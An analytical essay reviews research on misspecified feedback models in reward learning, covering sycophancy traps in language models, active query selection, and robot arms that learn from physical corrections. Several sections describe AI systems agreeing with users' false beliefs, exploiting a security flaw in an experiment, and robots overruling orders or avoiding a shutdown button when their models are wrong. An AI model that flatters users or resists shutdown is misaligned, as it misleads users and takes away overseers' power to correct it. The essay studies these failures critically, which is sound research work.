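People may give reliable feedback on most questions and misleading feedback on a few. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers labellers whose answers are biased on a fraction α of contexts. There they choose one answer with a probability of 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, depending on which of two possible worlds is the real one. The worlds differ in which answer is better on those contexts, and mistaking one for the other costs γ. Gaikwad proves that after n questions, a learner without further help has an expected loss of at least

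(γ / 4) × exp(−n × α × κ(ε))

where κ(ε) is about 8ε² when ε is small. He then introduces a *calibration oracle*, which identifies the affected contexts, and shows that with its help a learner can bring the loss down to η within

ln(γ / η) / (2αε²)

questions. He presents this second result as overcoming the limit set by the first.

The proofs do not establish that a learner without the oracle needs exponentially more questions. The exponential in the first formula describes a loss that shrinks quickly as the learner asks more questions. Solving the formula for n gives a minimum of about ln(γ / 4η) / (8αε²) questions, which depends on α and ε in the same way as the oracle's guarantee. Suppose the labellers are biased on 5 per cent of contexts, where they split 60 to 40, and the learner must reduce a possible loss of 1 to 0.01. Without the oracle it needs at least 790 questions or so, and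 with the oracle about 4,600 are guaranteed to be enough. The theorems therefore do not rule out that a learner without the oracle could be faster.

An oracle could still save human effort, because people would have to label only the flagged contexts, about 230 of the 4,600. Gaikwad's count doesn't reflect this saving because it includes every context the learner draws.

A more serious problem is that the oracle identifies where feedback is biased but not in which direction. If 60 per cent of labellers choose A, perhaps A is better and they tend to pick the better answer, or perhaps B is better and they tend to pick the worse one. The labels look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which is true. Gaikwad's method takes a majority vote on the flagged contexts, which works only if the learner already knows whether labellers tend to pick the better or the worse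 answer. Otherwise the learner needs other evidence, such as comparisons checked by an expert. Gaikwad recommends these for estimating the size of the bias, and they could also reveal its direction.

### Behaviour that produces its own evidence

So far the wrong model has had no influence on the data. In practice, a reward model affects which answers the main model produces, and developers may send those answers back to labellers. Suppose the developers working with the three-group panel train a new reward model in each round, and double the number of comparisons between the two answers that scored highest in the previous round. If the first ranking is A, C, B, they double the comparisons between A and C, and the next ranking is C, B, A. The third is B, A, C, and the fourth is A, C, B again. The ranking keeps changing in this cycle even though each reward model is the best fit to its own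 data.

If a loop of this kind settles, it settles in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. When a learner always takes the same action, one of its wrong models will fit the resulting data best. The action is an equilibrium if that model makes it look like the best choice. The learner then has no reason to change its action or its model.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an AI assistant that learns from users' approval. The learner is the assistant, not its overseer, but its assumptions about what earns approval are still a feedback model. When a user states something false, the assistant can agree or honestly correct them. Users approve of agreement with probability p(S) and of honesty with probability p(H). The assistant's model has only one parameter, θ, and assumes that users approve of agreement at rate θ and of honesty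 at rate 1 − θ. It therefore can't represent users who usually approve of both.

Under this model, an approved agreement and a rejected correction are the same kind of evidence, since each has a probability of θ. The best-fitting θ is simply the share of observations that are of this kind. If the assistant agrees in a share s of its answers,

θ = s × p(S) + (1 − s) × (1 − p(H))

and the assistant prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

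Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of honest answers and 60 per cent of sycophantic ones. An assistant that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2, expects users to approve of 80 per cent of honest answers, and stays honest. An assistant that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, expects users to approve of only 40 per cent of honest answers, half the true rate, and keeps agreeing. Both habits are equilibria. The tipping point is s = 0.75, and an assistant that agrees more than 75 per cent of the time will move towards always agreeing.

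A few honest answers may not be enough to stop the assistant preferring to agree. If one answer in ten is honest, θ is 0.56, and the model predicts that users will approve of 44 per cent of the honest answers. In fact they approve of 80 per cent. The assistant uses this contradicting evidence, but its single parameter also has to fit nine times as many sycophantic answers, so it still prefers to agree. Data from 300 answers would typically favour a model with separate approval rates for honest and sycophantic answers over the one-parameter model by more than 8,000 to 1, but the assistant has no such alternative to consider.

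In general, constant honesty lasts only if p(H) is above 0.5, and constant agreement only if p(S) is. Honesty is therefore secure from every starting point only if

p(H) > 0.5 > p(S)

If both approval rates are below 0.5, choosing either option makes the other look better, so the assistant keeps switching. An assistant that knew both rates would choose honesty whenever p(H) > p(S).

The threshold of 0.5 comes from judging answers one at a time. Users do this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI used data from those buttons in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. If labellers saw the honest and the sycophantic answer side by side, their choices would directly show which one they preferred.

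### Testing the trap on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families, including GPT-5 Nano and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. At each step, a simulated user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between the actions AGREE and CORRECT. It then received a satisfaction score of 0 or 1, drawn at random according to p(S) or p(H). Its instructions were to maximise this score and to look at its history to see what earned rewards. The models were not retrained and learned only from the last ten interactions, which the experimenters included in the prompt.

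The experimenters tested a 10-by-10 grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point, and measured behaviour over the final ten steps. The models almost never agreed with the false belief when honesty had a high approval rate and agreement a low one, and nearly always agreed when the rates were reversed. Results varied widely when both rates were high. When both were low, the models switched between the two actions more than anywhere else on the grid. Xu and colleagues take this as strong support for their theory.

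The patterns match the theory's predictions, but other explanations could also produce them. For example, results varied widely when the approval rates for agreement and correction were both high. Xu and colleagues pool all the settings in that quarter of the grid. Among the settings where the two rates differ, agreement has the higher rate in about half. A learner that knew the true rates would agree with the user in that half and correct the user in the other half, which would also produce a wide spread. Evidence for two equilibria has to come from runs with identical approval rates that end in different habits.

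The switching is harder to reconcile with perfect knowledge, but a short memory could explain it. Suppose a learner keeps a separate estimate for each action, assumes even odds for any action it has not tried recently, and always takes the one that looks better. If both approval rates are low, it keeps switching, because its estimate for the action it is trying falls below even odds. If both are high, it tends to stay with whichever succeeded first, because it soon remembers nothing about the other. This learner can represent the truth, yet it would probably produce much the same results.

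The two explanations predict different actions after some histories. Suppose the last ten interactions contain eight agreements, six of them approved, and two corrections, both approved. Under the one-parameter model, six of the ten observations favour agreement, so the assistant should agree. A learner that estimates approval separately for each action would get 75 per cent for agreement and 100 per cent for correction, so it should correct the user. Experimenters could put such histories in the prompt and see which action the models choose.

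A second experiment tested a trap caused by limits on what the learner can believe. The model could exploit a security flaw, for 100 points if it got away with it and −100 if the system caught it, or report the flaw for a guaranteed 10. Exploiting is the better choice only if the risk of detection is below 45 per cent. In the theory, a learner that can't believe in a risk above 10 per cent settles on 10 per cent however often the system catches it, so it values the exploit at 80 points and never stops. Models given a prompt describing an overconfident hacker did exploit the flaw almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. But the prompt also told them that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The experiment therefore shows that the models followed an instruction to ignore evidence, but it gives little evidence of whether they would do so without one.

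### Are language models learners of this kind?

The theory describes a Bayesian learner that weighs a fixed set of hypotheses and takes the action that looks best. Xu and colleagues justify applying it to language models by citing research that interprets learning from examples in a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference. Even if that interpretation is right, it doesn't establish which hypotheses a model considers. A language model can easily describe users who like both agreement and honesty, so the one-parameter limit needs separate evidence. Xu and colleagues instead assume that earlier training has led models to conflate user satisfaction with agreement. Their theorem about long-run behaviour also requires beliefs to settle as evidence accumulates, which a memory of ten interactions does not allow.

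The objection is stronger for reinforcement learning, where most worries about sycophancy lie. A basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded answers more likely, needs no beliefs about why users approve. If a share h of the assistant's answers are honest, the average push towards honesty is proportional to

h × (1 − h) × (p(H) − p(S))

With approval rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the push towards honesty is positive for every mixture of honest and sycophantic answers. An assistant that is honest 5 per cent of the time gets about a fifth of the push it would get at 50 per cent, so it may improve very slowly, but it does not slide back towards sycophancy, whereas the theory predicts that it would. If it never gives an honest answer, the push is zero and it stays sycophantic, but that is because it lacks data, which a correct model of its users would not supply.

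A reward model between the users and the assistant could bring the trap back. Suppose developers train it on approvals of the assistant's own answers, and it can only score honesty and agreement as opposite ends of one scale. At 90 per cent agreement, the best fit would then reward agreement more, as in the calculation above, and reinforcement learning would push the assistant further in that direction. A large network that sees the full text of each answer has no such built-in limit. The limit could only come from its training, for example if honest answers were too rare for it to learn to score them separately. In that case, adding more honest answers to the data should correct it.

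## Simulated learners: wrong assumptions, chosen questions and deference

Researchers can measure the error in an inferred reward only if they know the true reward, which they don't for real people. As Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* (2021), asking people what they want doesn't solve this problem, because researchers need assumptions to interpret the answers. Many experiments therefore simulate the person. The experimenters choose a reward, program a simulated person to act on it with some bias, and compare the reward the learner infers with the one they chose.

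### What the person could have chosen

A learner can infer the wrong preferences when it is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in a flashy package because she never noticed the cheaper, fuller bag in dull packaging next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

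The error grows quickly under the Boltzmann formula. If the shopper values one bag at 1 and the other at 0, a robot using β = 2 expects her to pick the one she prefers 88 per cent of the time, so after three purchases of the flashy bag it puts the odds that she prefers it at about 400 to 1. If the robot knew that she had noticed only the flashy bag, it would learn nothing about her preference from the purchases, because she would have bought that bag either way.

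Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in small grid worlds with patches of lava. The reward depended on how much lava a route crossed, how long it took and whether it reached a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route open to her. The learner inferred the reward from that one demonstration, first with the correct list of her options and then with a wrong list. *Regret* is how much worse the learner's own route was with the wrong list than with the correct one. The researchers drew 24 random pairs of lists for each kind of error.

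| Learner's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Usual effect on the learner's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | Varied | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong list often made no difference to the learner's route. The high mean in the last row comes from a few runs with very high regret, and one run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it.

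These disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. For example, a person who dislikes lava and whose only routes cross 9 or 10 squares of it will tend to take the one with 9. With the correct list and β = 0.5, a learner inferring whether she likes or dislikes lava computes odds of 1.6 to 1 that she dislikes it. If its list instead contains routes that cross 1, 5 and 9 squares, it computes odds of 55 to 1 that she likes it.

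Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, and their averages support this. But adding the 10-square route to the wrong list in my example only brings the odds down to 23 to 1. A long list also has a drawback that their experiments leave out. When a person does something that isn't on the list, the learner can detect at once that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. With a long list, people do something unlisted less often, so the learner has fewer chances to detect the error.

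Most of the lists were random, but one experiment used a bias that people might have. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end to people. Her best such route was long and crossed lava. The learner assumed she had rejected a route that avoided lava but didn't end at the goal, and the learner's regret was 0.67.

A labeller who compares two answers but skims one and misses its best paragraph is in much the same position as the shopper, even though the list of options seems obvious. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, so we don't yet know how much this matters for comparisons.

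### Treating a bias as random error

A learner can also have the right list of options and be wrong about how the person picks from it. Chan and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, loss-averse or biased in several other ways, in small random decision problems with 64 possible rewards. They scored each learner by its log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that ignored all the evidence would give each reward a probability of 1/64 and score 4.16. Learners that wrongly assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational could do worse than that.

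This requires overconfidence as well as a wrong model. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which makes the learner treat the person's choices as strong evidence. At β = 0, the learner would keep its starting beliefs and score 4.16, while a learner that ends up assigning the true reward a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

In one of their examples, a person in a grid world looks only four steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward without considering a second one farther away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one. Telling the learner that people are short-sighted corrects most of this error, even if it assumes the wrong number of steps. In many of the simulations, assuming the right type of bias was enough to do much better than the Boltzmann learner.

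A bias can even help a learner that knows about it. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same way whatever the reward, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information about the reward, out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so the learner gained 0.70 nats, information that is lost if a learner treats her short-sightedness as noise.

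People also change as they gain experience. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning a task. The learner inferring their preferences chose among 25 possible rewards, and initially gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent. When it assumed that such a demonstrator had fixed habits, that probability was barely higher after 181 demonstrations. It did about as badly when it assumed that a demonstrator with fixed habits was still learning. A learner that knew the demonstrator was improving, but had the details wrong, usually did much better. The early demonstrations were the most misleading, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them. The same presumably applies to labellers who are still working out their instructions.

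Some wrong assumptions are safer than their opposites. A person might just do a task, or might choose actions to teach the learner. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Milli and Dragan in which a learner that wrongly assumed it was being taught always did worse than one that wrongly assumed it wasn't.

### Learners that choose their own questions

So far the learner has taken whatever feedback it was given. Labels are expensive, so researchers often let the learner choose which comparisons to ask about. In the standard method, the learner starts with a probability for each possible reward. For every question it could ask, it works out how likely each answer is under each reward and how each answer would change its probabilities. It then asks the question with the largest expected change, updates on the answer and starts again. The quantity it maximises is

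expected gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each reward's prediction)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A question is valuable if the rewards that the learner considers possible make different, confident predictions about the answer.

A learner might consider two rewards equally likely and choose questions by expected information gain. On one question, the first reward predicts answer A with 90 per cent probability and the second with 10 per cent, so the expected gain is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. On another question, both predict A with 95 per cent probability, so the expected gain is zero and the learner never asks it. If people would in fact choose B four times out of five on that question, the learner won't discover that both predictions are wrong.

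Asking the question anyway would not correct the error, because both rewards give the surprising answer the same probability and the odds between them would not change. Someone could detect the error from the answers only by checking whether either reward predicted them well. Without that check, the error could be attentionally stable. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the general problem that, when the model is wrong, expected gain can favour questions that look informative under that model but aren't.

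The questions a learner chooses can also make a wrong model look right. For example, a learner might fit a straight line to the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. If its measurements are equally noisy everywhere, its model implies that measurements at the two ends are the most informative. But the line y = x meets the curve at both ends, so repeated measurements there will never reveal that the line is off by 0.25 in the middle.

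The average squared error of this line is 1/30, six times that of the best possible straight line. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) divides such errors into parts. Here 1/180 comes from using a line at all and 5/180 from where the learner measured. In more complicated models, a third part can add to the other two or partly cancel them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports a similar problem with robots. When the true reward was nonlinear, a learner that assumed a linear reward asked only about the boundaries, while a more flexible learner found better questions.

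Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested this on simulated people who chose whether to accept a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. When the simulated people did, the learner reached the same accuracy faster by choosing its questions than by asking random ones. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, a learner that chose its questions predicted their answers less accurately than one that asked random questions. The gap persisted over 100 questions and tended to be larger when the learner's model was further from the truth.

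They also ran simpler experiments with lines and curves, where the best questions depend only on the model and not on the answers so far, so a learner could choose all its questions in advance. Lopsided data and a wrong model are therefore enough to cause the harm in those experiments, without any answers steering the learner away from contrary evidence.

Making the learner assume noisier answers removed almost all of the gap in those experiments. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues gave this noise-tolerant learner the questions that the original learner had chosen. It did almost as well as with its own questions, so the improvement came from less confident predictions, not better questions. The learner still has the wrong model, and it now assigns higher probability to answers that contradict that model, which could make the error harder to notice.

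Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. The learner assumed that people added up a weighted score for each patient. Some of the simulated people instead used if-then rules, let one feature change the importance of another, or considered features that the learner couldn't see. When the mismatch was small, questions the learner chose still beat random ones. As the mismatch grew, the advantage shrank. With people who used if-then rules, for example, chosen questions did no better than random ones when there were few features, and one of the two methods for choosing questions did slightly better when there were many. In some settings, chosen questions did worse than random ones.

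This result is milder than that of Sloman and colleagues, perhaps partly because the two studies use different measures. Keswani and colleagues count how many choices the learner predicts correctly, while Sloman and colleagues use a score that heavily penalises confident errors. Assuming more noise may therefore improve that score without increasing the number of correct predictions.

In the kidney simulations, changes of mind did more damage than ordinary noise in the answers. When there were ten features and the person's preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions, chosen questions did no better than random ones for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse, because the learner had picked them using answers that no longer applied. But the better of the two methods kept its advantage even when the answers were very noisy.

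A more flexible reward model can help. In a simulated human-robot task in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear model stopped improving while it still got more than 10 per cent of preferences wrong, but a flexible one kept improving under the same rule for choosing questions. In the same work, a standard information-based rule needed more questions than random choice did once each outcome had enough dimensions, so doing worse than random questions is not by itself a sign of a wrong model.

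### When a learner overrules an order

Orders are a form of feedback, and a learner that acts on its own estimate of what someone wants may disobey one. There is a reasonable case for allowing this. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over in the snow but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. They prove that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with the right model of them does better on average by acting on what it infers they want than by always obeying.

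The argument fails if the robot's model leaves out something that matters to the person. Suppose a delivery robot works in a house with a short route and a long one. The owner orders the long route whenever the baby is asleep, which accounts for 20 per cent of orders, and the short route otherwise, but the robot's model includes only route length. The best-fitting reward at β = 1 favours the short route by ln 4, or about 1.4. The robot therefore always takes the short route and treats orders for the long one as mistakes, although they were all correct.

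Changing β would not help. Milli and colleagues prove that for a robot using maximum likelihood, a wrong β only rescales the reward it infers and does not change its actions.

In the simulations, each person cared about ten features and chose among ten actions. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than those with the correct list, and still did better than robots that followed every order. Designers who are unsure which features matter are therefore safer including too many than too few.

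Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. A maximum-likelihood robot that has received only one order will follow it if any reward its model allows would make the ordered action the best one. The robot can therefore obey its first ten orders and check, for each, whether it would have followed that order had it been the only one. If the answer is often no, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

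The check wouldn't help the delivery robot. A single order for the long route makes sense if the owner likes long routes, so the robot would pass the check. The contradiction appears only when the robot considers several orders together. If there were three routes and the owner ordered the middle one, the check would work, because a preference for longer or shorter routes wouldn't by itself make the middle one best.

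Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another way a robot with a broken model can pass the check. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a setting in which a robot tries to serve a person whose reward it doesn't know.) The robot might record a good action and a bad one as the same action because it can't tell them apart. It would then predict the person's orders perfectly while always doing the bad thing. If it can't tell shutting down from some other action, it could pass the check and still never shut down when told to.

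Carey's main example is a game in which the robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows which is right. In a tenth of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54. The robot then prefers to carry on whether the outcome is good or bad, even if it can infer which from an order to shut down. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5 per cent of the time, so the person loses 2.5 on average from these cases. Since the most anyone can gain from the game is 2, no way of giving orders makes it worth playing.

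A wrong prior can have the same effect, as Carey notes. Suppose the robot in the same game has the correct reward function, and the person gives the wrong order once in 200 times. The robot should stop if it estimates the chance of the bad outcome at more than 1 in 26. One shutdown order multiplies the odds of that outcome by 199, so the robot will ignore the order if its initial estimate was below about 1 in 5,000. Further independent shutdown orders could still make it stop, unless its initial estimate was exactly zero.

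Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown mechanism that engineers can verify and that doesn't depend on the rest of the robot's model. In the game, a robot with a built-in rule to obey shutdown orders is worth 0.9 to the person on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. Theorems showing that robots will defer to people also need strong conditions. In *Human Control* (2023), a CIRL agent reliably shuts down if, among other conditions, it knows what the person has observed and the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

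These robots act for a person, while an AI overseer judges another system's work, so applying the results to overseers is an inference. The nearest equivalent for an overseer is a person telling it that one of its verdicts is wrong. If the overseer treats that correction as one more piece of evidence, its existing model determines how much the correction counts.

### From small models to large networks

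Many of these learners fail because their reward models are too simple. A large network can represent curves, if-then rules and sleeping babies, provided its input contains them, so I expect this kind of failure to matter less at scale. But a larger network doesn't help with wrong assumptions about the person, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for which parts of an answer the labeller noticed.

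We also can't tell from the simulations where a large network will be confidently wrong. Most of the simulated learners keep an explicit probability for each possible reward, but large networks usually don't, so developers have to estimate their uncertainty in some other way. The choice of questions then depends on that estimate as well as on the network's feedback model.

The benefit of choosing questions may not carry over to language models either. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences between their own answers. Choosing the pairs improved win rate little or not at all over picking them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. Their rule also differs from the one in the simulations, because it first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then the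 pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. The model already has a strong preference on those pairs, so this rule might catch some confident errors that the rule in the simulations would never test. The experiment doesn't show whether it does, because other AI models supplied the labels and the researchers didn't plant a known error.

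## Studies with people: robots that notice they cannot explain a correction

Unlike simulated people, who care only about what their programmers wrote down, a real person who shares a kitchen with a robot may care about things the robot's designers never considered. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The person beside it wants the cup to stay close to the table and pushes the arm down, but the robot's list of things people might care about does not include distance to the table.

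A standard learner would shift towards whichever objective on its list best explains the push, even if that explanation is poor. For example, it might conclude that the person wants the cup further from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates whether any of its objectives explains the push well.

### One push, two unknowns

The robot uses the Boltzmann-rational formula with costs in place of rewards, so it expects people to favour motions with a low cost. The cost is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to the laptop, and an objective θ is one set of weights. Instead of using a fixed β, the robot treats β as unknown too, and keeps a probability for every combination of the two:

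new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(push | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β)

Suppose the robot considers two objectives, and the person can either push the arm or leave it alone. Both objectives count the push as worse by one unit of cost. The robot starts with even odds on the objectives and on whether β is 0 or 5. If β is 0, the push has a probability of 0.5. If β is 5, it has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067. The belief in β = 5 therefore falls from 50 per cent to

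0.0067 / (0.5 + 0.0067) ≈ 1.3 per cent

The belief over objectives doesn't move, because both predicted the push equally badly.

A robot with β fixed at 5 would also have stayed undecided in this case. Estimating β helps when one wrong objective is less wrong than the other. If the push is worse by two units under the second objective, the robot with a fixed β becomes 99.3 per cent sure of the first, even though the push was very unlikely under both. The robot that allows for β = 0 becomes only 50.3 per cent sure.

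A low β thus keeps the robot from learning a false lesson, but it also makes the robot disregard the push, even though the low value reveals a gap in the robot's model. Repeating the push makes the robot more confident that the person's request for the missing thing is noise. In the example, after ten identical pushes, the robot still considers the objectives equally likely and is almost certain that β is 0.

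An unexplained push can also make the robot learn less from other feedback. Suppose the next push scores +1 under the first objective and −1 under the second. It would normally raise the robot's belief in the first objective from 50 to 75 per cent, but after one unexplained push the belief rises only to 50.7 per cent. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by estimating β separately for each push, although their method for full demonstrations uses a single β for all demonstrations.

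The designer decides what the robot does with a correction it cannot explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low for every objective, a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what they meant, while an assistive robot could discard the push and carry on.

### Three experiments with a robot arm

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing, so the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the person's force u with the smallest force u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

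estimated β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the force and λ is the weight the model gives to human effort. Suppose only the downward part of a push changes a feature in the model. If a person pushes 3 units down and 1 sideways, the wasted effort is 10 − 9 = 1. If they push 3 down and 4 sideways, it is 25 − 9 = 16, and β is one sixteenth as large. A low β suggests that the robot's features can't explain the push, so the robot learns less from it. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this step on pushes whose purpose they knew.

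In the first test of the full calculation, twelve people demonstrated a task by guiding the arm by hand from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features (efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop) and 19 possible weightings of them. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weighting with a high β. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model didn't cover, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over the weightings and favoured the lowest values of β.

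The method was less reliable in two other scenarios. In one, the person started in a different position, and some routes that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently took such a route as a sign that the person cared about the laptop. In the other, participants kept the cup close to the table, a feature the model included. The best route under the model drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot couldn't clearly identify their objective from a single demonstration, though it could from all 12 together.

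For the second experiment, the researchers asked another 12 people to push the arm once, to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They calculated β for each push with different features in the model. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to change a feature missing from the model also changed known features by accident, so a robot that assumed every push was about the features it knew would have learned something false.

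In the final study, 12 participants corrected a robot that learned as they pushed. There were four tasks, because the robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and its model either included the relevant feature or lacked it. Each participant tried every task with both a fixed β and an estimated one. The experimenters showed participants the desired motion beforehand, and measured regret as the difference in features between that motion and the robot's.

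When the robot's model lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights shifted less as it learned (p = 0.0025). When the model included the feature, neither measure differed significantly, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with 12 participants. Participants also reported less unintended learning with an estimated β (p = 0.0046). But they didn't rate that robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted, or at understanding how they wanted it done. This makes sense, because disregarding a push keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

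### Giving control back to the person

A robot can also respond to a low β by doing less. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), a person steers a simulated arm with a keyboard while the robot helps. In a test run towards a goal missing from the robot's list, its belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, because beliefs over the listed goals have to add up to 1 and this goal fitted least badly. But β stayed low for every goal, so the robot left the person in full control.

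In a study with 11 users, this robot caused less error and effort than standard assistance when the person's goal or skill was missing from its list, and did about as well as no assistance. Users could then teach it the new task with five demonstrations. Zurek and colleagues warn that the robot could mistake a very clumsy user pursuing a known goal for someone with a new goal.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested what happens without such a check. Eighteen people steered a real robot arm towards an object that stood behind and between two others, and only those two were on the robot's list of possible goals. The robot calculated its confidence in a goal by giving a weight of 0.7 to how close the arm was to it and 0.3 to whether the person's joystick commands agreed, so it stayed confident while people steered elsewhere.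 They did significantly worse than with no assistance, and none of them preferred the robot's help. They could still reach the object because the robot never had more than 80 per cent of the control.

### What a low β can't reveal

When a robot's model includes many possible objectives, one of them can often fit a person's push reasonably well by accident. The robot may then mistake a gap in its model for slight noise in the person's behaviour, as Bobu and colleagues point out. Suppose a push meant to correct a missing feature has a 10 per cent chance of looking like a deliberate change to each known feature, independently of the others. With 3 known features, the chance of at least one false match is 27 per cent, and with 20 it is 88 per cent. Bobu and colleagues expect that exposing such mistakes will take a lot of varied feedback, because one wrong objective is unlikely to explain all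 of it.

One push changes many features at once, so the feedback has to vary in a way that separates them. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, trained several models on arm movements that led away from a laptop with a cup beside it. None of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one model did. But the researchers produced all the feedback themselves, so we don't know whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

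Bobu and colleagues' method also can't distinguish a missing objective from an error in how the Boltzmann formula models the person. The people who lowered the cup gradually had an objective that was in the model, but they didn't pursue it as the formula predicted. Adding a feature addresses a missing objective, but a wrong model of the person calls for a better account of how people choose and what they believe.

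### When people are wrong about the world

Reward learners usually assume that people know what their actions will lead to. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how people's feedback changes with their beliefs about those outcomes. In their online experiment, 211 people, mostly undergraduates, helped a cartoon elf plan routes to a cookie across grids with holes. Everyone had the same goal, but the researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and others that the elf could slip into a hole from the tiles next to it. They also randomly varied whether the pictures showed grass or ice.

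Participants then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes, and gave feedback in three games. In the first they chose between two routes, and in the second they dragged points on a route to correct it. The third was a version of an off-switch, in which they placed obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan again from there. The elf never carried out a plan, so participants could not find out whether the ground was slippery. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely it matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than for stable ground.

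They used *mediation analysis* to split the effect of the instructions on feedback into a part that went through people's beliefs and the rest. The part through beliefs is a × b, where a is the effect of the instructions on rated risk, and b is how much feedback changes with rated risk among people who read the same instructions. The effects below are in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that "stable" instructions lowered the rated risk or made the feedback less cautious.

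| Pictures | a | b | Effect through beliefs (95% interval) | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.33 | 0.45 | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.48 |
| Ice | −0.92 | 0.36 | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) | −0.66 |

In total, the instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation with either set of pictures. The measured belief accounted for just over half of this shift with the grass pictures and about a third with the ice pictures. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the problem.

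There is good evidence that the instructions caused the total effect, because the researchers assigned them at random. The split is less certain because they didn't assign beliefs at random. People who rated the route as riskier may have been more cautious in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for earlier answers and behaviour. The remaining effect could reflect beliefs that a single five-point question missed, or participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

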